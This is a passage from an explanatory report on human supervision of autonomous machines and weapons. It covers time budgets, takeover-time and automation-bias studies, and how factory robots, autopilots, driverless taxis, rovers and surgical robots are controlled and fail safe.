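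Scharre retells Perrow's main example, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. A leaking seal led to the shutdown of two cooling pumps. Within 13 seconds, several automatic safety systems had started and the operators had switched on emergency cooling. But someone had left a valve in the emergency system closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. The operators took eight minutes to discover the closed valve. They took two hours and twenty minutes to find another valve, which had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape. They could not act correctly until they understood what was wrong, and in the time budget this understanding can take far longer than all the other steps.

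In financial markets, automated systems can also cause harm by reacting to each other. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of US shares lost nearly 10 per cent of its value within minutes. Investigators first blamed a program that sold in 20 minutes what would normally have taken hours to sell, and the high-speed trading programs that reacted to those sales. Others have since disputed that account, though automated trading at least made the fall worse. Regulators responded with "circuit breakers", which give people time to intervene by halting trading when prices fall too quickly, but opposing armies have no regulator who can pause both sides.

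Scharre measures the danger of an autonomous system by its "damage potential", the damage it could do after failing and before a person could correct it. This depends on the task, the surroundings, how fast the system acts and how long the person takes. For weapons, it also depends on ammunition and range. Suppose a faulty weapon attacks every ten seconds and its supervisor needs a minute to stop it. It could make six wrong attacks, or four if it carried only four missiles. A hundred of these four-missile weapons with the same fault could make 400. If the weapon needed approval for each attack, it might still make one wrong attack, but an alert operator could prevent a second.

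The time budget shows whether a person can prevent the first harm, and damage potential shows how much more may follow. A supervisor who is too slow to prevent the first harm can still be very useful by limiting later harm. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* says one reason armed forces have an incentive to keep people involved in decisions is that autonomous weapons might attack their own side faster than anyone could intervene.

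Damage potential leaves out how often the system fails, so one has to combine it with the chance of failure. A fast weapon that almost never fails may do less harm overall than a slow one that fails every week. Scharre's comparison also assumes that the person approving attacks has enough information to judge them; an operator who approves every attack would not reduce the damage.

### Why speed is hardest to supervise where mistakes are worst

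Speed reduces the time a person has to intervene and often increases the harm. Doubling a car's speed quadruples its braking distance and the energy of a crash. Some fast machines, such as letter sorters, are harmless, and some slow ones are dangerous. But designers often automate a task because people are too slow to do it, and people will then usually be too slow to correct the machine.

The models therefore support reading the ICRC's remark about timescale as a claim that speed restricts which forms of control are possible. Scharre describes the steering wheel of an autonomous car in dense, fast traffic as "merely the illusion of control", particularly if the driver is not paying attention. The wheel may also make it less clear who is responsible, since the driver seems to have had a choice.

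### Four responses

One way to give the person more time is to slow the system down. Another is a compulsory pause, such as the one the ICRC suggested in 2019, which would guarantee an alert and time to respond before any attack. The pause would have to be longer than the link delay plus the time the person needs for all four steps.

The ICRC's suggested safeguard allows either authorisation or intervention but, as with levels 5 and 6 of the ten-level scale, only a weapon that needs authorisation holds its fire if the operator misses the alert. A 30-second pause gives an operator 30 seconds for one alert but only six seconds each for five that arrive together, so guaranteeing enough time would also require a limit on how many attacks one person supervises. In the missile example, any pause long enough for the operator would let the missile through, so the safeguard would in effect ban that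 use unless it included an exception.

Users can also narrow the system's limits. Under the exposure model, a smaller area, a shorter running time and fewer kinds of target lead to fewer mistakes, while less ammunition reduces the damage from each failure. Setting limits also lets people make some judgements in advance, when they have more time. A commander may have an hour to study which air routes pass near a base, while the operator will later have five seconds to judge an approaching object. Somebody still has to review the limits as conditions change.

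A fail-safe can act faster than any person, but it has to detect that something is wrong and have a safer state to move to. Scharre distinguishes three designs for an unmanned weapon that loses contact with its operators. A "fail-safe" weapon attacks only targets that people have already approved, and a "fail-dangerous" one may also use limited force to defend itself. A "fail-deadly" one may attack new targets by itself, so losing the link makes it more autonomous when nobody can correct it.

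Backups can also fail together. The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had emergency generators for power cuts and walls to keep out floods. In 2011 an earthquake cut the plant's outside power and caused a tsunami that went over the walls and disabled 12 of the 13 generators. Adding more safeguards helps less than it seems to if a single event can defeat them all. A person with a stop button helps partly because people tend to fail in different ways from machines, but only if the person has time to press it.

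If none of this is enough, the remaining choice is not to use the system. Perrow recommended comparing the worst that a complex, tightly coupled system could do with the consequences of the alternatives, and giving up some systems. For missile defence, the alternative may be losing a ship and everyone aboard. Scharre counts more than 30 countries that have acquired defences with supervised autonomous modes, but finds the case for fully autonomous attack weapons much less clear. Unlike a crew with a missile ten seconds away, an attacker can often wait for a better communications link or choose another weapon.

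## Experiments on people supervising machines

A time budget is useful only if we know how long people take to notice a problem, understand it, decide and act. Researchers have measured this most often with drivers of automated cars. In a typical experiment, a volunteer sits in a driving simulator and may read or play a game while software drives. A sound or message then signals the volunteer to take over, and the researchers measure how long the volunteer takes to brake or steer.

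### How quickly drivers take over

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for particular groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Part of this range comes from drivers' choices. Volunteers who had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign took 0.87 seconds, while volunteers in another study who saw a 60-second countdown took nearly 20 seconds. People with time to spare check their mirrors or adjust their seat first, so Zhang and colleagues distinguish drivers' ability to take over quickly from their motivation to do so. The overall average mixes the two, so designers cannot use it as the amount of warning drivers need.

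Comparisons within a single study are more informative, because the experimenters change one condition and hold the others constant. Zhang and colleagues calculated these average differences:

| Condition | Change in takeover time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 |
| Eyes closed before the request | +1.19 |
| Other traffic on the road | +0.49 |
| Visual task without a handheld device | +0.29 |
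| Request the driver could anticipate | −0.54 |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and type of signal come from no more than five studies each. Drivers were one second faster the second time, and about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request. These effects matter most for rare failures, because someone who supervises a reliable machine in real service may wait months for the first failure and will have neither advantage. Most of the studies also tested each volunteer under several conditions, which means many of the recorded times come from people who had just practised.

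Busy surroundings also slow people down. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles on takeovers in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. In one of the experiments they list, young drivers with nothing else to do took an average of 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds (standard deviation 1.17) in heavy traffic. If the times followed a bell curve, about one driver in six would have needed more than 4.7 seconds in heavy traffic. Takeover times usually include more very slow responses than a bell curve predicts, and crashes depend more on those slow drivers than on the average one. The published averages may also be too low, because they leave out volunteers who never responded.

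More warning helps, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier review that judged less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and another that considered 10 seconds adequate. With very little warning, drivers may respond quickly but brake or swerve dangerously. According to Liang and colleagues, too long a warning can make the outcome worse, partly because a driver who sees no danger may dismiss the request as a false alarm. They propose that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a margin. This can work only if the car detects the problem early enough.

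People in real cars sometimes respond much faster than people in simulators. Liang and colleagues calculated an average response time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers in four manufacturers' cars. However, these were test drivers, who expect to intervene, so ordinary owners may well be slower.

A driver can still be in danger after taking over. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, examined 6,206 takeovers on real roads, in cars that steer and control their speed while the driver supervises. In 65.6 per cent of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system switched off. In 2,031 cases, the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5 per cent of those, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the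 five seconds before it. When drivers braked, time to collision reached its minimum an average of about 1.2 seconds after the switch. A simulator study that stops measuring when the driver first touches the pedal misses this period. The road recordings include only takeovers that happened, so they cannot show how often a driver should have intervened and did not.

### Remote control with a delay

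Remote operators also lose time to link delay. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) describes tests over a real wireless network, in which commands took about 100 milliseconds to reach the vehicle and signals took about 300 milliseconds to return. A car at 108 km/h would travel 12 metres in those 400 milliseconds, not counting the operator's reaction time.

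*The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) reports an experiment in which people drove a mobile robot under six different delays. Their speed and accuracy first dropped significantly when the delay rose from 200 to 300 milliseconds. They slowed down deliberately to keep control of the robot. The published statistics imply that only ten people took part, so the threshold is approximate. Slowing down is a sensible way to cope with delay when the task doesn't require quick reactions, but the remote driver of a car in fast traffic may not be able to slow down safely.

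How much harm a delay does depends on the task. In *ExtremControl* (2026), operators controlled a humanoid robot with their own body movements while the experimenters gradually added delay. The share of ping-pong balls the operators returned fell from 80 to 20 per cent. They could still stack cubes, but took 10.1 seconds instead of 7.6, because a cube stays where it is until the operator is ready. Since both tasks used the same robot and method of control, the comparison directly demonstrates the ICRC's point about timescale.

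### Better routine performance, worse recovery

Supervisors can also respond badly because the machine has been doing too much of the work. In 2014, four human-factors researchers pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the versions in each experiment from least to most automated, using the functions and levels that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had proposed, and calculated how closely this ranking matched the rankings for performance, workload and situational awareness. A correlation of +1 would mean that the measure rose with every increase in automation, and −1 that it fell with every increase.

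| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when it fails and the operator does the task by hand | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situational awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

On average, more automation improved the joint performance of people and machines when the automation worked and worsened it when the automation failed. Researchers call this the "lumberjack effect", because a taller tree falls further. Individual experiments varied. Recovery from failure got worse in five of the nine that measured it. Situational awareness fell in five of eleven, stayed the same in four and rose in two. Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, on operators scheduling several drones, was among the four with no change. The result for workload narrowly missed the usual threshold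 for statistical significance. The method uses only the order of the results, so it cannot show how much recovery deteriorates.

The trade-off seemed sharpest where automation went beyond gathering and analysing information and began to choose actions. Across the six experiments that made this comparison, the correlation between the degree of automation and recovery was −0.90. One likely explanation is that people who choose the actions themselves stay aware of what is going on. The result supports the advice of Parasuraman and colleagues to automate the handling of information more fully than decisions. But only two of the six experiments measured recovery, so the correlation is weak evidence for a general rule.

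Li, Wickens and colleagues had people control a simulated space robot arm with automation at different stages of the task, in both routine and abnormal situations. In one of the 18 pooled experiments, by the same four researchers, each increase in automation improved routine performance and reduced workload but also reduced situational awareness. Such an operator would feel that everything was going well while becoming less prepared for a failure.

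Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that researchers can use experiments like these to predict how people will perform in a complex workplace. They share Perrow's view that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and so behave in essentially unpredictable ways. They would prefer to derive design principles from observations. If they are right, the pooled results are still a reason to expect a trade-off, but a designer cannot use them to find the best level of automation for a power station or an air-defence battery.

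Studies of partly automated cars also conflict. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, report that drivers' workload was at an unsuitable level in some earlier studies and similar to that of manual driving in others. Some researchers also recorded a marked increase in glances away from the road, while others did not. These differences may partly depend on what drivers do with the attention that automation frees. According to *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of earlier studies, drivers who take up other tasks become less aware of the situation than they would be in manual driving.

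### Accepting wrong advice

A supervisor who responds in time may still follow a machine's mistaken recommendation. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who did much of the early research on automation bias, described it in 1996 as a shortcut people use instead of checking for themselves. It leads to errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine gave no alert, and errors of commission, in which they follow wrong advice. Cummings argued in 2004 that time pressure can make the bias worse, a particular concern for military decision aids.

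Much of the early research concerned pilots or used small samples. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each belonged to their country's military or an enemy's. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

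Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. How readily they did so after AI advice depended on their knowledge of AI and experience with it. With other factors held constant, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge can make people overconfident in AI, and that people recognise its limits as they learn more.

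Participants who were better at the task also relied less on the machine. Those who got every practice picture wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect practice score. Participants relied on the advice more in the harder rounds, where the pictures hid more of the aircraft. A supervisor may therefore be most inclined to accept the machine's answer when it is hardest to check. Changing an answer is sometimes right, so these rates measure how much people relied on the advice, not how often it misled them.

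### Cadets and AI target advice

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, where the US Army trains future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the survey group.

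Those percentages understate the problem because they include many trials in which the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for other differences, the predicted rates of accepting it were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, even though the picture contained enough information to reject it.

Cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well tested the source was. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the researchers described it as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when it was still in testing. For the public, the figures were 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. It made little difference to the cadets whether the advice came from a machine or a person. This is desirable behaviour in a supervisor, provided that the description of the testing is accurate.

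Kahn and colleagues also report a probably misleading figure, that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make excessive distrust a much bigger problem than excessive trust. They counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, saw the AI agree and kept the answer would therefore count as having rejected correct advice, if the analysis included that trial. The number of trials suggests that it did. Each cadet completed five easy rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI, so one would expect about 236 × 5 × 4/9 = 524 easy trials with AI advice, close to the 516 in the analysis.

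It is unclear why the cadets were less prone to automation bias. They knew more about AI and did better on the practice task, getting 77 per cent correct against the public's 52 per cent, but the difference in automation bias remained after adjusting for both factors. Military training is a plausible cause, but the groups also differed in nationality and took the test three years apart. Fewer than half of the cadets the researchers contacted took part, and all the participating cadets were students who had yet to become officers.

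The procedure may have reduced the bias in both groups, because everyone had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice. An operator whose software presents a target from the start has not first formed an answer of their own. The experiment also tested only errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. A supervisor who fails to notice that an air-defence system has missed an aircraft makes an error of omission, which better resistance to bad advice would not necessarily prevent.

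Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more errors of automation bias with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Making a system more reliable therefore leaves its supervisor fewer errors to catch, but the supervisor may also catch a smaller share of them. If a system's errors fell from 100 to 10 and the share its supervisor caught fell from 80 to 50 per cent, the number that got through would fall from 20 to 5. That is a fourfold reduction, compared with a tenfold reduction in the system's own errors.

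A 2025 review that Kahn and colleagues cite suggests that the most effective designs encourage people to question the machine's output and check it independently. Explanations are less dependable, since those that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Checking takes time, however, so it is least feasible where people have the least time to act.

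### Leaving part of the job to the operator

Designers can leave supervisors part of the task instead of asking them to pay more attention. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared three versions of a targeting task: one fully manual, one fully automated, and one in which the computer located and identified the target but the pilot controlled weapon release. Pilots who controlled weapon release responded faster on a separate monitoring task than pilots under full automation. Tracking error was higher in the manual version than in either automated one. Leaving the release decision to the pilot can therefore improve performance as well as preserve responsibility, at least when the pilot has time to make it.

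A robot can also do less than it is capable of, for instance by asking its operator for help it does not strictly need. Smith and colleagues, who interviewed space engineers in 2023, cite experiments in which this "performative autonomy" improved operators' situational awareness, both in space tasks and in tasks with long communication delays. But when one person supervises several robots, every unnecessary question adds to interaction time, which lowers the fan-out and takes attention away from robots that may need it. In the four-drone experiment by Cummings and Mitchell, operators lost the most time to problems they had not noticed. Additional questions would help only if they drew attention to those problems rather than distracting from them.

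Smith and colleagues interviewed five people, mostly managers or executives, but did not test levels of autonomy. The interviewees' views show how organisations choose levels when experiments do not settle the matter. One company let people abort its robot's operations to increase trust, although an abort at the wrong moment could have made the situation more dangerous. Another interviewee had given astronauts tasks that the mission did not require so that they would feel involved. Several interviewees trusted operators less than the software, and one worried about a person "grabbing the stick" and burning all the propellant. Some planned to keep people more closely involved in a new type of mission until they had tested the robot in space.

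Having a person in the loop is therefore not good evidence that the person makes the system safer. To find out, one would have to test the system with and without human intervention, including cases where the person intervenes by mistake.

### What the laboratory leaves out

Across the experiments, people do worst when a failure surprises them and the warning is short. The evidence on what helps is much less consistent. Practice clearly speeds up takeovers, but none of the 18 pooled automation experiments trained people by exposing them to failures beforehand. The pooled analysis found no effect of clearer displays, but it included too few experiments to rule one out. In driving, a sound or vibration can make takeovers more than a second faster than a visual signal alone, but also indicating where the hazard is makes almost no difference to takeover time. It may still help the driver choose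 a better response, which takeover time does not measure.

Failures are also far too common in the laboratory. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes a simulator experiment in which each participant had nine takeovers. Each request came between 30 and 60 seconds after the automation started, or about 80 requests per hour of automated driving. Experimenters cannot practically pay people to sit in a simulator for months to record one response. But participants know that something will go wrong soon, which removes much of the surprise, one of the main things a study of rare failures ought to test.

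The participants are often unrepresentative as well. Students took part in 14 of the 18 pooled automation experiments, and recent takeover studies still rely on them. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) used 41 people from a local university, with an average age of 23. Age may matter little, since Zhang and colleagues found it had no consistent effect on takeover time, but experience and training could matter a great deal.

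Only five of the 129 takeover studies used a real car. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people in simulators may feel little risk and so have less reason to hurry. Frequent failures make people look faster than they would be in real use, while the lack of danger may make them look slower. Nobody knows how far these errors cancel out, so the direction of an effect is more reliable than its size in seconds. The uncertainty is greater for weapons, because a cadet identifying aircraft on a screen cannot kill anyone by making a mistake or be killed by hesitating.

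## How civilian robots are controlled in practice

Engineers and regulators have had to decide how much human control to require for civilian machines. Their decisions show what they considered acceptable, and accident records sometimes show whether they were right. The table compares five kinds of machine in service.

| Machine | Task | Environment | Timescale | Who can intervene | Fail-safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
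| Factory robot | Repeats programmed movements | Fenced cell, or floor shared with workers | Under a second to a collision; runs for whole shifts | Workers with a stop button | Stops or slows when someone comes too close |
| Aircraft autopilot | Holds height, speed and course | Controlled airspace | Often minutes at cruising height, seconds near the ground; runs for hours | Either pilot | Disconnects with an alarm, leaving the pilots to fly |
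| Driverless taxi | Does all the driving within set limits | Mapped city streets with pedestrians | Seconds or less to a collision; runs for hours | Remote staff, mostly by giving advice | Pulls over or stops |
| Planetary rover or undersea vehicle | Explores and takes measurements | Poorly known ground or water, usually without people | Slow movement, but long gaps between messages; runs for hours to years | Distant operators, after a delay | Rover stops and waits; undersea vehicle floats up |
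| Surgical robot | Moves instruments or cuts bone | Prepared patient in an operating theatre | Under a second to serious injury; runs for hours at most | Surgeon and staff beside the patient | Instruments lock or cutting stops |

### Factory robots

A factory robot can swing a heavy load fast enough to kill a worker. Its movements are highly predictable, so the danger comes mainly from people entering its space, and factories have traditionally fenced robots off. Under a 2012 US industry standard that the ICRC describes, a robot in autonomous mode must make an emergency stop if anyone enters the fenced area. Workers must also have a manual stop that overrides all other controls, cuts power to the moving parts and stays in force until someone resets it by hand. Losing power must not make the robot drop a dangerous load, such as a car engine. Of these safeguards, only the manual stop depends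 on someone watching the robot.

The current international standard is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised in 2025. Its first part, *Robotics* (2025), covers the robot itself, and the second, *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025), covers how a factory installs and uses it. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, the new edition sets lighter requirements for the control systems of very weak robots than for those of all others. It also includes earlier guidance on robots that work beside people. In hand guiding, a worker controls the arm directly by leading it. Power and force limiting allows only gentle contact. Speed and separation monitoring makes the robot slow down or stop before it can touch anyone.

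Separation monitoring stops a robot automatically when a person gets too close, so the required distance includes no allowance for human reaction time. Suppose a worker walks towards a robot arm at 1.6 metres per second while the arm moves towards the worker at 1 metre per second. The sensors take 0.1 seconds to react and the arm takes another 0.4 seconds to brake. Before the arm stops, the worker covers 0.8 metres and the arm about 0.3, so the sensors must detect the worker at least 1.1 metres away, plus a margin for error. If the arm moved at a quarter of the speed and braked in a quarter of the time, the distance would fall to about 0.36 metres, making it practical for robots and workers to share a floor.

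A robot's safety near people also depends on what it is doing. ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, an article supplied by the chip maker Analog Devices, reports that the committee behind the standard discourages the word "cobot". The committee considers the application collaborative, not the robot, and holds that any robot can work beside people with the right external equipment. An otherwise safe arm becomes dangerous when someone fits it with a knife. ISO also limits its standard by application, excluding military, underwater, airborne, space and medical robots from both parts, so the other machines in the table need their own rules, as do weapons.

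### Aircraft autopilots

Aviation regulators put more effort into preventing failures. The European and US rules that the ICRC quotes require aircraft systems, including autopilots, to work under any foreseeable operating condition. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, which usually means the loss of the aircraft. Any catastrophic failure must also be "extremely improbable", meaning that it is not expected to happen during the entire operational life of all aircraft of that type.

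Their guidance translates this into a chance of about one in a billion per flight hour. If 5,000 aircraft each fly for 60,000 hours, the fleet will fly 300 million hours, and the expected number of each kind of catastrophic failure is 0.3. No test programme could demonstrate such a rate, because 95 per cent confidence would require about three billion hours without a failure.

Engineers estimate a system's reliability from the reliability of its parts. If two independent channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, both should fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. This method works better for hardware than for software, because two computers running the same program can make the same mistake at the same moment. The ICRC notes that many civilian robot standards concentrate on hardware, largely because software reliability is hard to verify.

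The rules also preserve the pilots' ability to take control. Each pilot must be able to disengage the autopilot quickly, and the autopilot must not create an unsafe condition if the crew overpowers it by applying force to the controls. An autopilot that can no longer operate reliably typically disconnects with an alarm, leaving the crew to take over. This is reasonable for two trained pilots who usually have time to respond, but not for a passenger in a driverless taxi, who lacks both the training and the time. Even a trained crew can fail to recover, as when the crew of Air France 447 lost their aircraft after such a disconnection in 2009.

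### How driverless taxis lost their drivers

In 2019, the ICRC reported that there were no genuinely self-driving cars in private use and that regulations generally allowed tests on public roads only with a driver who could take over. California had already permitted driverless testing since April 2018, according to a background paper from the California State Assembly (2026). Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It has since expanded to cities including San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

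Waymo's cars do all the driving without supervision, but only within an "operational design domain", a set of operating limits that can cover streets, speed and weather. According to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. A driverless car that can no longer continue safely has to reach a "minimal-risk condition" by itself, usually by pulling over and stopping.

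Stopping can also cause problems. During a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars froze without working traffic lights and blocked other vehicles, as Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) recounts. Pulling over can be worse. In October 2023, a driverless taxi from Waymo's rival Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had thrown into its path. It stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Pulling over would have been sensible after most collisions, but the software had not detected that she was under the car.

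### Remote staff who advise

Driverless cars still get help from people. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's remote staff neither steer the cars nor watch them continuously. The software sends them a question when it is unsure, and it can use or reject the answer. In February 2026, about 70 people were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars.

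If the whole fleet were on the road, the fan-out formula implies that each car would on average have to drive without help for at least 42 times as long as an exchange with a person takes. If only half the fleet were out, it would be about 20 times as long. Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three cars, according to the website Human Progress, but have since relaxed the rule.

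Queues can form even when the average workload is low. Suppose a blackout leaves 1,000 cars needing help at once, and each request takes one person 30 seconds to answer. With 70 people answering, the last car would wait about seven minutes. That wait is inconvenient if the car is parked at the kerb but could be serious if it is blocking a fire engine.

Companies differ in how much they let remote staff do. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, does not let anyone steer them remotely. Aurora told the US senator Edward Markey that a lorry whose request to remote staff goes unanswered will make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Tesla lets remote staff drive a car as a last resort, at no more than 10 miles per hour (16 km/h). Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car out of a fast lane at 2 miles per hour, but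 it told Markey that nobody had used the tool outside training.

Tesla and Waymo allow close to direct control only at speeds where delay matters little. During a total delay of 0.4 seconds, a car travels less than 2 metres at Tesla's speed limit for such control and 36 centimetres at Waymo's.

Senator Edward J. Markey, who wants stricter federal rules, sent the same questions to seven autonomous vehicle companies. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office found that average one-way delays between vehicle and remote operator ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and criticised the absence of any common limit. Delay is a serious objection to remote driving, but it matters less when the operator only gives advice, since a person usually takes seconds to read and answer a question and the car keeps controlling itself in the meantime.

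Wrong advice from remote agents is a bigger problem. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one case. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car's software prompted a remote agent to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop signs were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

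Markey's office asked whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow link had supplied outdated information. The licence is an unlikely explanation, because the agent worked in Michigan and Waymo's staff with foreign licences work in the Philippines. But the case contradicts the companies' assurances that their software would ignore unsafe advice. In a kind of reverse automation bias, the software accepted a person's answer without enough checking and abandoned a correct decision.

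Remote staff cannot help with the fastest decisions. In another investigation, the NTSB describes a Waymo car in Santa Monica that was travelling at 17 miles per hour (27 km/h) when it braked and hit a student, who reported minor injuries. A remote agent then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The car had to rely entirely on its software and brakes to avoid the student.

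### The safety record and the current rules

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million kilometres) without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Compared with people driving the same distance in the same areas, they had 82 per cent fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95 per cent fewer that caused serious injury or death. The second figure is based on only about three crashes, against an expected 58. Deaths alone are still too rare for a firm comparison, since US roads average a little over one per 100 million miles.

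Waymo calculated these figures itself, and they depend on how it counts human crashes. Because about 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported to the police, Waymo adjusts the human rate upwards, to 3.77 per million miles. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56. Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74 per cent lower, so the adjustment does not account for most of the difference.

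The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison using data from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, than human drivers had. The researchers sorted the crash reports themselves but relied on Waymo's count of about 50 million driverless miles.

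In April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted rules that require companies to earn permission in stages (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to offer a commercial service. Each stage requires 50,000 test miles for cars and 500,000 for heavy lorries. At the human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, an ordinary driver would have only about 0.2 such crashes in 50,000 miles, so covering that distance without one is weak evidence that a vehicle is safe. Judging whether it is safe depends much more on the "safety case" that California also requires, a structured argument that the vehicle, its software and the company's operations are safe.

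The rules also set standards for remote staff. Companies must respond to calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an order. If a problem emerges, the California DMV can restrict a fleet's size, speed or operating area, or the weather in which it operates, without putting a driver back in every car.

Federal regulators have approved some robotaxis without steering wheels. Amazon's company Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 of them over two years (Funk, 2026, *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*). Regulators have also proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars (Law360, *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*). But in July they were still developing requirements for how driverless vehicles behave on the road (Claims Journal, 2026, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous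 Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*).

### Rovers and undersea vehicles

A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, depending on the planets' positions. NASA's Perseverance rover moves at only about 4 centimetres per second, but it could cover nearly 100 metres during a 40-minute exchange of signals. An operator who saw a ledge in the rover's pictures could not stop it in time. Operators therefore send a plan, often for a whole day, and the rover's software picks a safe path between the points they choose. If the rover tilts too far or its wheels slip too much, it stops and waits for instructions.

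Waiting works well on Mars because nothing is likely to run into a rover, and engineers can study a problem for days before they respond. But NASA's rover Spirit sank into soft sand in 2009, and months of careful work failed to free it.

The small helicopter Ingenuity, which flew on Mars from 2021, could not wait in mid-air for instructions. None of its flights lasted more than three minutes, so each was over before anyone on Earth could have influenced it. Its last flight, in January 2024, ended with damaged rotor blades after it had flown over sand with too few visible features for its navigation camera to track. People had chosen the route in advance, so their control over the flight depended on how well they could predict whether the camera would be able to track the ground.

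Under water, how much direct control operators have can depend more on the communications link than on the depth. Many deep-sea robots are connected to a ship by cable, and their operators steer them by live video. An untethered vehicle surveying the same seabed faces an equally difficult environment, but it must communicate by sound, which is too slow for direct control, so it acts largely by itself.

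When something goes wrong, an untethered underwater vehicle usually drops weights and floats to the surface, where it can report its position by radio. It cannot do this under ice. The British vehicle Autosub2 disappeared beneath an Antarctic ice shelf in 2005.

### Surgical robots

In surgery, where a slip of a few millimetres can cut an artery, robots have usually remained under close human control. Most copy a surgeon's movements instead of choosing their own. The surgeon sits at a console and moves two handles, and the robot repeats the movements on a smaller scale and filters out tremor. On the widely used da Vinci system, the instruments lock if the surgeon's head leaves the viewer. Staff beside the patient can then remove the instruments and continue by hand.

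A surgeon can operate a robot remotely if the link is fast enough. In 2001, surgeons in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg, with a delay of about 155 milliseconds between moving their hands and seeing the result. Other surgeons stood beside the patient in case the link failed.

Bone surgery allows more autonomy than soft-tissue surgery. Since the 1990s, some robots have milled bone by themselves, following a plan that a surgeon has approved. Staff clamp the bone in place, the robot stops if the bone shifts, and the surgeon can stop the robot at any time. Milling bone is as irreversible as cutting soft tissue, but a clamped bone keeps the shape it had on the scan, while soft tissue stretches, bleeds and moves as the patient breathes.

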